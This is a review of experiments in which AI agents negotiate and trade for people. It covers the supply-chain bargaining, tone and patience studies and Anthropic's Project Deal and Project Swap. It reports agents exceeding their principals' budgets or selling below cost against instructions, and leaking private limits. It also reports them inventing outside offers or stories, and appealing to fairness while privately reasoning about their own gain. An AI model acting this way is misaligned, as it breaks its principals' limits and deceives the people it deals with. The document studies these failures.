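| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The models nearly always reached a deal, and most of their deals were close to the best possible. But they took almost three rounds on average, while rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The strongest models took the longest. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations but did not change the total surplus or how the two sides divided it.

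The three weakest models accepted losing deals in almost a fifth of negotiations, although they were instructed not to. GPT-4o-mini, at 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, at 20.0%, accounted for nearly all of these deals. The third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, had a rate of 2.9%. It is the only one of the three that reasons, meaning that it works through a problem at length before answering. But the other two are also the oldest models, so this experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods, as in the example of the 60 units. In the other 29, the seller sold for less than its costs, which it could have checked with one multiplication.

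Liang and Xu conclude that the stronger models need only light monitoring, while the weak ones need a program that verifies both sides' profits. But there is little reason to leave the program out even with the stronger models, since it costs almost nothing to run. When the strongest models from the three companies bargained with one another, they made three losing deals in 1,440, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a company that signs thousands of contracts would probably see several. The program's check depends on the demand forecast being right.

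The model also affected who got the surplus. When copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These figures don't show which model bargains best, because the same model was on both sides. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, took 91% of the surplus as a buyer from a copy of itself, but only about 60% from GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro. As a seller, it kept 27% against those two. Much of its success as a buyer against itself therefore came from facing a weak seller. Gemini-3-Pro did best in the mixed pairs, with 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

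When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the stronger one did better on either side, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more in simulated retail sales. Strength was a poor guide to results across companies, since Qwen3-Max was among the strongest models but the worst seller of the three. Liang and Xu recommend simulating the exact pairing of models before delegating. That is sensible for a firm that controls both sides or knows its supplier's system, but most principals won't know which model they face. All nine models are now out of date, and Liang and Xu expect the exact shares to change with each new version.

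### Numbers or free text

Liang and Xu repeated the main experiment without messages, so the agents could only propose quantities and payments and accept or refuse offers. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible surplus that the agents captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. For four of the nine models, removing messages also changed how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Buyers using GPT-5-mini got 42% of the surplus with messages and 51% without them, but with Google's two stronger models, sellers did better without messages.

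In the sale of a house, where only the price was at issue, Shah and colleagues found an even smaller difference between bargaining in conversation and bargaining with numbers alone. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Each of four OpenAI models bargained against a copy of itself 100 times. Shah and colleagues compared them with people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study. The people's median price was $230,000 in both formats, halfway between the limits. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000 in both formats, which left the seller no better off than without a sale. The other two models' prices differed by no more than $500 between formats.

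Conversation gives an agent more ways to make mistakes. Sellers run by three of the models often told the buyer their limit early on, against their instructions. Removing the conversation didn't fully fix this, since a seller can also reveal its limit by offering it too soon. Some agents also lied. GPT-o4-mini invented an outside offer in 7% of conversations, compared with 3% for people. In the supply-chain negotiations, some agents appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own gain.

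A designer who knows every issue to be negotiated therefore loses little by using numbers alone. Free text is more useful when the parties may need to raise something the form leaves out, such as whether Department B could use the laboratory at weekends, though neither experiment tested this.

### Tone

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents negotiated with one another in a round-robin tournament. The final round had three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. The preliminary and final rounds produced 180,098 negotiations in total. The researchers ranked the agents by how much they got for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how satisfied their opponents were, and how few turns they needed.

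A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs) and, separately, for dominance (firmness and pushing for one's own interests). An agent can be both warm and dominant. Across all negotiations, warm agents did better than cold ones on everything from their own earnings to their opponents' satisfaction.

Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. Hypothetically, a dominant agent that earns 60 points per deal but reaches a deal only 70% of the time would average 42 points, while a warm agent that earns 50 points per deal and reaches one 90% of the time would average 45. In the chair sale, both dominance and warmth improved agents' results, even after counting the failed talks.

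In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and used more positive language, and all three behaviors were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

The competition's results don't establish that warmth caused the difference, because participants chose their agents' tone themselves, and those who chose a warm one may have written better instructions in other ways. The ranking also rewarded being liked, which gave participants a reason to avoid extreme hostility. The satisfaction scores came from AI agents, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that such scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.58).

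Preparation may matter as much as tone. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations had instructions to reason before it spoke. It had to set out its goals, value each item, set an acceptable range and a walk-away point, and estimate the other side's priorities. It then compared several strategies and hid all of this from its opponent. Opponents gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the competition. Another agent did very well on price by tricking its opponents into revealing their positions, but finished in the bottom 12% for satisfaction.

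### Patience

In bargaining theory, patience is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after another round of talks. With a patience of 0.9, a deal worth 100 today is worth 90 after one round and 81 after two. With a patience of 0.4, it is worth 40 after one round. The more patient side loses less by waiting, so it should get more of the surplus.

Liang and Xu wrote a patience of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 into each agent's instructions and told both agents both figures. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the buyer got 71% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in theory for perfectly rational bargainers. With the figures reversed, the buyer got 40%, compared with about 13% in theory. The splits shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to even.

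Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single driver of the division because it accounts for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that their analysis explains. But the analysis explains only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total. They compared patience with the model's tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer, but not with which company made the model. The average buyer's share differed by 30 percentage points between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models, almost as much as the 31-point effect of swapping the two patience figures. A safer claim is that patience is the strongest of the influences a principal can change by editing the instructions.

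A principal can tell its agent that it is more or less patient than it really is. Agents exchange offers in seconds, while the real cost of delay may come from weeks of approvals, so Liang and Xu tested whether principals would earn more by giving a different figure. For principals whose true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers when their instructions gave the true figure. As buyers, four models did best with the true figure, and the other five earned more on average when the instructions understated the principal's patience. GPT-5-mini gained $234 per contract this way, compared with a total surplus of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. For principals whose true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best as sellers when their instructions exaggerated it to 0.9.

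In practice, these gains would probably be smaller. Liang and Xu calculated them by picking the best of three settings after seeing the results, and they kept the opponent's patience fixed. If both principals adjust their agents, some of the gain may disappear. Both agents also knew the stated figures for certain, whereas a real opponent would have to guess and might not believe a seller that claims it can wait forever.

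A designer can leave patience out of an agent's instructions. When Liang and Xu did this, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 and the share of the possible surplus hardly changed. A limit on the number of rounds is then the simpler way to control delay. How much delay matters depends on how much value is really lost each round. At the rates in the original instructions, slow agreement cut the agents' share of the best possible surplus from 95% to 66%, but if a round takes ten seconds, the true loss may be close to zero.

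### Opening offers and bargaining power

Opening offers in the supply-chain negotiations were often too simple. Sellers that went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the 40 units that suit low demand and the 80 that suit high demand, so the offer was wrong for every buyer. A rational seller would aim its first offer at a buyer with high demand, who would accept it, and wait for a buyer with low demand to make a counteroffer. Buyers that went first did much better because they knew the demand, proposing 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low.

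Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus and did well against models that made moderate counteroffers. The advantage disappeared when it bargained with a copy of itself, and the two sides split the surplus almost evenly. Liang and Xu also report that opening and final payments moved closely together, but this is weak evidence that a high opening causes a better result. Demand affects both payments, so they would be related even if the opening made no difference.

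In the house sale, Shah and colleagues tested whether agents would use a strong position. They gave one side a good or bad outside offer together with low or high time pressure, and left the other side neutral. A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had a description of the house and its neighbourhood:

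| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini each reached the same price every time, at opposite ends of the range. GPT-o4-mini got strong sellers a much worse price than weak ones. Only GPT-4.1-mini got strong buyers a better price than weak ones, and no model did the same for sellers. Without the description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-o4-mini settled at $225,000 in all four situations.

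Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is limited because they tested only four small, cheap models from one company. The supply-chain results suggest that newer models do respond to bargaining power, at least when it is given as a patience figure and a formula that converts that figure into profit. Even then, they responded too weakly. A designer therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will use a good outside offer just because its instructions mention one. Entering the offer as the reservation value in the profit check at least stops the agent from accepting anything worse.

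### When toughness pays

The experiments seem to conflict on whether an agent should be tough. In the competition, warm agents did better because dominant ones ended more talks without a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations, holding out was more profitable. GPT-5.2 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini waited 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and made $931 a contract compared with $680.

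One reason is that the risk of failing to reach a deal differed. Liang and Xu's agents knew that a profitable contract existed and that they would get nothing without one. Nearly all of them eventually agreed, so a tough agent risked little except delay. Vaccaro and colleagues' dominant agents faced a real chance of leaving with nothing, so the same agent could do well in one setting and badly in the other.

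The number of issues also matters. When the only issue is price, whatever one side gains the other loses, so a firm agent has an advantage as long as the talks don't collapse. When there are several issues, the agent has to find out which ones the other side cares about, as A's agent did when B asked for all the money but only half of the hours. An agent learns more about this by asking questions than by repeating its demands. In the rental and job negotiations, the agents that created the most value were warm without being very dominant. The supply contract had two terms, but only the quantity affected the total surplus, and the payment divided it. Once the agents had worked out the demand, they had little left to discover.

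All three studies looked at single deals, in which annoying the other side has no later consequences for an agent if the two never meet again. Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result with the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs that cooperated first tended to score well. But Axelrod's programs, unlike the negotiating agents, met the same opponent many times in a row, so an opponent could return their cooperation. Vaccaro and colleagues leave open whether warmth becomes more or less valuable when agents remember earlier deals. For someone selling a used bicycle to a stranger, the evidence favours an agent that is both friendly and firm about the price. But the two departments will have to share the laboratory again next year, and none of these studies tested how a hard bargain now would affect them then.

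## Markets where agents traded for real people

Nobody in those experiments owned the chair or wanted to live in the house, so no one could explain their wishes badly to an agent or dislike the deal it made. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since run two markets in which agents traded real people's belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week of second-hand trading among Anthropic employees in December 2025, and *Project Swap* (2026) describes a book exchange.

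### The same market four times

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Everyone had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what the person had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

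The agents traded in Slack, the company's messaging system. A program gave them turns at random, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer on someone else's item or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language, without the form for binding offers that Liang and Xu used. They couldn't consult the people they represented once trading had begun, and nobody approved the deals. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

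Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one. They rated the results of all four before they learned which one was real or how the markets differed.

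Comparing Opus users with Haiku users could mislead, because someone with desirable things to sell will do well with almost any agent. Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare how the same person did with each.

In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and about a third of the listed items sold. One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In one of the markets, the agent announced that it wanted a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered it a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs, at a price of about $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. Rowan's agent stayed in character, but in its first message it told every seller the most it could pay. Agents in the simulated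 house sale also revealed their limits.

### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic estimated how outcomes changed when a person's agent was Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the estimate if the two models were equal, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
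| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The two extra deals are a large effect, since participants averaged about 5.7 deals per market. The price effects come from comparing sales of the same item in different markets. These effects are modest in dollars, but the average price was only $20.05 and the median $12. Someone who made five deals through Haiku would be about $13 worse off on price alone.

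Opus got $3.64 more on average for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. Some individual gaps were much wider. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

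Comparing average prices probably overstates the gap. Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 on average and to Opus for $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model when the item is the same, so the two kinds of pair were probably trading different items. The same-item estimates have a milder version of this problem, because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic warns that it may have overstated the effect on prices if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

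The price effects don't show whether the group gained, only who got more of the surplus, because the extra $2.68 that an Opus seller received came from the buyer. More deals should mean more surplus, provided the agents understood what their principals wanted. But a painting can sell only once, and each buyer's budget was limited, so Haiku users might otherwise have made some of the extra deals that Opus users made.

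The totals don't suggest that the stronger model led to more deals. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, while the other three, two mixed and one all-Opus, averaged about 199. This is weak evidence, since the other all-Opus market could have raised that average. A market of only Haiku agents would have been a better test, but Anthropic didn't run one.

### A disadvantage that people didn't notice

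After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06, both near the midpoint. Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

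Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did worse and didn't seem to notice. Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets, so they could see what else might have happened, but they didn't know which model had produced which result. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) argues that people didn't notice because they could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That would be true in an ordinary market, but not in this experiment.

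The ranking is weak evidence either way. If users had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would still arise about a third of the time (p = 0.345). But a survey of 28 people could also miss a real preference for Opus. If two thirds of all such users preferred their Opus results, a survey this size would show a statistically significant majority only about 38% of the time.

The average fairness scores may also fail to show unfair deals. Suppose 1 on the scale meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller. A strong agent might score 3 on deals where it overcharges as a seller and 5 on deals where it underpays as a buyer. Its average would be 4, the midpoint, even though everyone had rated the deals as lopsided.

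People may have had good reasons to prefer what Haiku got them. If the Haiku agent found someone a bicycle and the Opus agent didn't, the few dollars Opus saved on other items would hardly make up for it. Prices don't capture this. The closest measure in the study is satisfaction ratings, which favoured Opus by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain. The evidence that people lost money is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how much the loss mattered to them. Anthropic says it didn't design the experiment to study this question in depth.

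Even with those doubts, the finding is worrying. Customers who know they are getting poor service can complain or switch, which gives the provider a reason to improve. Participants in Project Deal couldn't reliably pick out the better agent even after seeing four sets of results, and someone who delegates the sale of a bicycle will see only one.

### Friendly and aggressive instructions

Some participants cared about how their agent behaved as well as what it earned. One reminded Claude that he would be trading with coworkers and said he wanted them to think he was nice. Another asked his agent to start with very low offers and negotiate hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

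Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The items that sold went for about $6 more, but aggressive sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the price difference shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also easily be due to chance.

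Anthropic infers that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the comparison is uneven because it assigned models at random while participants chose their own instructions. An asking price is also an instruction. Aggressive sellers' toughness may have earned them money if it led them to ask more for the same kind of item, but not if they simply owned better items. These explanations are hard to separate because each person gave the same instructions in all four markets. The safest reading is that telling an agent to be tough added little beyond the effect of a higher asking price.

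### Swapping books

In Project Swap, published in September 2026, Anthropic employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they'd enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's. Project Deal had no such record of what people wanted to compare with what their agents believed.

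The agent put 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, in the same order as its principal. That is a rank correlation of 0.22, which is fairly weak. One person's score of 61% could easily be luck, but an average of 61% across a few dozen people is very unlikely to be.

Anthropic reasonably calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though some of the agreement may come from books that most people like.

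Anthropic reports that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. In an invented example of how this can happen, Dana, Eli and Fay each bring one book. The table shows how much each person would enjoy each book, out of 10.

| | Thriller | History | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, who brought the poems | 9 | 4 | 2 |
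| Eli, who brought the thriller | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Fay, who brought the history | 2 | 4 | 9 |

If they all keep their own books, they get 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points. If Dana and Eli swap, and Eli then swaps with Fay, everyone gets their favourite and the total is 26. But if Fay mentions a history that she enjoyed, her agent might wrongly conclude that she would rather keep the history than have the poems. Dana and Eli would still swap, but Fay's agent would turn down the swap with Eli, and the total would be 9 + 5 + 4 = 18. Every agent would have traded sensibly given what it believed, yet the group would gain only 9 of a possible 17 points. Fay would lose 5 points because her agent misread her, and Eli would lose 3 even though his agent understood him perfectly.

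The total would also be 18 if Fay's agent had known her tastes but never talked to Eli's agent. The final allocation alone therefore can't show whether the agents lacked information or traded badly. One way to find out is to give the agents people's real rankings and run the trading again. If the losses mostly disappear, they came mostly from the interviews, and better bargaining would do little to reduce them.

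The same failure occurred in Project Deal, where one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had the snowboard, which he would have mentioned if asked. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. The day with the dog went ahead without harm, but a false statement like that could cause trouble in a rental application.

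Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because here Anthropic varied the instructions itself instead of relying on what participants asked for.

A stronger negotiator may do little for the group as a whole. If the agents already trade well, better haggling can remove little waste, and much of a strong agent's advantage may consist of getting its own principal a book that somebody else also wanted. A stronger model could still help everyone if it got more information from the five-minute conversation.

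### When people write the instructions themselves

In both of Anthropic's markets, Claude interviewed people before an agent acted for them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas and Misra of the University of Chicago and Lee of the University of Michigan instead had participants write their own instructions for agents that negotiated for them as buyers and sellers in an experimental market. They compared the results with those of people negotiating directly with each other in the same setting. Neither Project Deal nor Project Swap was designed around that comparison.

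In *Agentic Interactions*, outcomes were, if anything, more spread out when agents negotiated than when people did. The evidence that delegation failed to narrow the differences is firmer than the evidence that it widened them. One might have expected delegation to make people's results more alike, because some people haggle confidently and others give in quickly, while agents running on the same model should be equally able negotiators.

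To find the source of the spread, Imas and colleagues had each agent negotiate with many opponents. If two sellers' agents use the same model and face the same buyers, but one gets $10 more, the difference must come from their instructions. The researchers found systematic differences of this kind, which were related to who had written the instructions and what sort of person they were. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more.

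Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes a summary in which researchers describe "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals, as a possible new source of inequality. The researchers also warn of "specification hazard", roughly the risk that the instructions fail to capture what the principal wants.

Agents can widen the spread in earnings and still leave everyone better off. For example, two sellers who would have made $40 and $60 by haggling for themselves might make $45 and $85 through agents, so both gain even though the gap between them doubles. Whether delegation is good for the group depends on the average as well as the spread, and on whether the lowest earners do better than they would have alone.

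Anthropic acknowledges that its finding about instructions is somewhat in tension with this work. The tension probably arises partly because the studies varied different things. Liang and Xu point out that Imas and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the people, while their own supply-chain experiments kept the basic instructions fixed and varied the company that made the model. They also cite a later version of the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, with 286 people writing instructions and 182,812 negotiations, which found that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on results. A study that varies only the instructions can show that they matter, but not whether they matter more than the model.

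Project Deal also looked at only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness. A fluent writer might instead tell the agent to work out its walk-away point before making an offer, as the agent that earned the most in two of the competition's scenarios did. Friendly and aggressive people may be equally likely to think of that.

The interview could be another reason for the difference. An interviewer that asks everyone for their prices and preferences gets usable instructions even from a careless principal, so it may have hidden differences in skill that show up when people write their own instructions. If so, a good interview would be an inexpensive way to help people who aren't good at instructing agents. A test would randomly assign people either to write their own instructions or to be interviewed, with the same model acting for both groups.

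### Colleagues, small sums and one developer

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to say that Opus got better prices than Haiku for these participants, but they were not a typical group. They worked for the company that built the agents, had volunteered, and, as Anthropic jokes, were possibly abnormally willing to let AI play a large part in their lives. That probably inflated their enthusiasm. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes, but the question was hypothetical, and they had just spent a week watching their agents trade with money their employer had given them. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and those who found the experiment tedious were probably less likely to finish it.

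Few people study a $12 sale closely. They might notice a weaker agent if it were selling their car, but they would also have more to lose. The price disadvantage in Project Deal was about an eighth of the average price, which would come to $2,500 on a $20,000 car. The experiment doesn't show that the gap would stay the same percentage at that price, and the buyer and seller would probably check the car's market value first.

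The agents also faced no adversaries. The traders were colleagues who would meet in person to hand over the goods, which gave them a reason to be fair that strangers or companies wouldn't have. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it expects that agents in a commercial market may face attempts to manipulate them or extract their principals' secrets. The gap between strong and weak models could be much larger there if weak models are easier to trick, but a market of friendly coworkers can't test this.

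Anthropic was also testing its own products, and it has a commercial interest in finding that a stronger model is worth having. It did publish results that complicate that finding, including the 17-to-11 split, with the data and full statistical analysis in an appendix. Claude also did nearly everything in Project Deal, which is a harder problem to fix afterwards. It interviewed the participants, traded on both sides of every deal and judged who had asked for aggressive bargaining. In the supply-chain experiments, some models did very differently against a copy of themselves than against another company's model, so a market with agents from several developers might produce different prices.

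Project Deal didn't include a market in which the same employees haggled for themselves, so it's unclear how much the agents helped. Many of the items might otherwise have gone unsold, in which case the 186 deals are a clear gain. But if the employees would have made similar deals through an office noticeboard, the agents saved them some time and added the risk of an unwanted purchase, such as a second snowboard.

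Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, so it can't show what happens to people who trade without one. Baronchelli points to an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers, some described by people and some by language models. The assistants favoured the descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. If agents that buy and sell have the same bias, people who write their own listings could lose sales to sellers who have even a weak agent.

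## How delegated bargaining goes wrong

The traders in Anthropic's markets were colleagues who weren't trying to trick anyone. In less friendly experiments, agents overspent, lost to stronger opponents, took the first offer they got, believed false claims and lied. Some of these failures only move surplus from one party to another, while others reduce the total.

Suppose a bicycle is worth £400 to a buyer and £250 to its owner, so a sale creates a surplus of £150 at any price. If the buyer's agent pays £300, the buyer gains £100 and the owner £50. If it carelessly pays £450, the buyer loses £50 and the owner gains £200, but the surplus is still £150. If the agents fail to agree, the £150 is lost. And if the bicycle is the wrong size, and so worth only £100 to the buyer, a sale at any price leaves them £150 worse off in total.

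The £450 sale matters even to someone who cares only about the total gain. People who expect to be on the losing side will stop using agents, so a failure that only moves money from one side to the other today can prevent worthwhile trades later.

### Breaking the principal's limits

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers tried five budgets, from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale cost. They told buyers to refuse any price above the budget and sellers to refuse any price below cost. These are some of the rates at which agents did it anyway:

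| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The averages understate the risk for people with little money. Buyers' agents overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, which was true of three of the five budgets. If the overall figure is a plain average across all five, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in almost one in five cases with those three budgets. As a seller, it accepted a loss in up to 18.5% of cases when the buyer couldn't afford even the wholesale cost. Newer models do better, but the weakest ones that Liang and Xu tested still accepted losing deals in 19.2% of their negotiations.

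An instruction is therefore a poor safeguard. A payment program that refuses anything over the limit, much as the profit check refuses bad offers, is better, but it still depends on the agent passing on the right total. Zhu, Sun and colleagues didn't test such a program. An auditor can find breaches by comparing each payment with the limit in force at the time, which is one reason to keep a signed mandate.

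A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from overpaying within it. When buyers' budgets were 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail. In the transcripts, the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend. The buyer's agent told it, despite instructions to keep the budget private unless necessary, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 didn't overpay in this way.

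Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Part of this difference arises because an agent that keeps to a budget below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues also saw agents with generous budgets accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible.

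A principal can guard against both problems by giving the agent a target price and keeping the true limit in the payment program, where the agent can't see it or reveal it. The agent will then turn down some worthwhile deals above the target unless it can check with the principal. To test whether an agent is leaking or relaxing, an auditor could have it make the same purchase twice with different budgets and see whether it pays more when the budget is larger.

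Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep bargaining too long. Some buyers' agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. This happened mostly with weak models on low budgets. If no deal was possible, the extra rounds wasted only computing time, but if the seller's minimum was acceptable, both sides lost the entire gain from a deal. Repeated offers are easy to detect, so a program can end the talks or alert the principal when the same offer appears several times in a row.

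### Losing to a stronger agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the cost of a capability gap by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The average prices are high because the products included houses.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average price | Change from two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,423,090 | – |
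| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

Measured by the change in price, a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Sellers lost an even larger share of their profit. For a seller whose costs are 80% of the usual price, a 14% price cut removes 70% of the profit.

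A likely reason for the difference is that both sides knew the retail price and started near it. The strong buyer got only about 6% off from the strong seller, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid about 6.5% more, whereas a weak seller could lose much more than that. In Project Deal, where the goods were mostly second-hand and had no common retail price, the stronger model's advantage was about the same for buyers and sellers.

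When the deal goes ahead either way, one side's loss is the other's gain. A stronger seller can also reduce the combined gain by holding out too long and losing sales. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit per sale but completed few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced profit per sale with the number of sales and made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest seller.

Participants in Project Deal who had the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. A private seller can at least compare an offer with recent prices for similar goods before accepting it, and a company with many contracts can compare the prices that different models got for the same item. A fixed price removes the stronger agent's advantage by ruling out haggling, but it also blocks every trade in which that price is more than the buyer would pay or less than the seller would accept. These results suggest that someone who can afford a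 strong model only some of the time would do better to use it for selling.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

An agent can negotiate well with one business and still do badly because it never compares that business with others. Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where assistant agents bought meals or building work for invented customers from agents representing invented businesses. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating. The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and at nothing otherwise.

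For example, a customer might value a meal that meets every requirement at $24, when meals cost $12 on average. The customer gains $12 by paying the average price. If a suitable restaurant charges $15, the customer gains only $9, and the other $3 goes to the restaurant. If the agent buys a $12 meal at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating, the meal is worth nothing to the customer, who loses $12. The choice also wastes the $12 gain available elsewhere.

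The agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, but when hiring contractors it still took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Businesses in such a market would profit more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

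Taking the first of several equally good offers loses nothing, so these rates don't show how much the habit hurt customers. There is stronger evidence of harm from a test in which the researchers gave agents more search results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early and won, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

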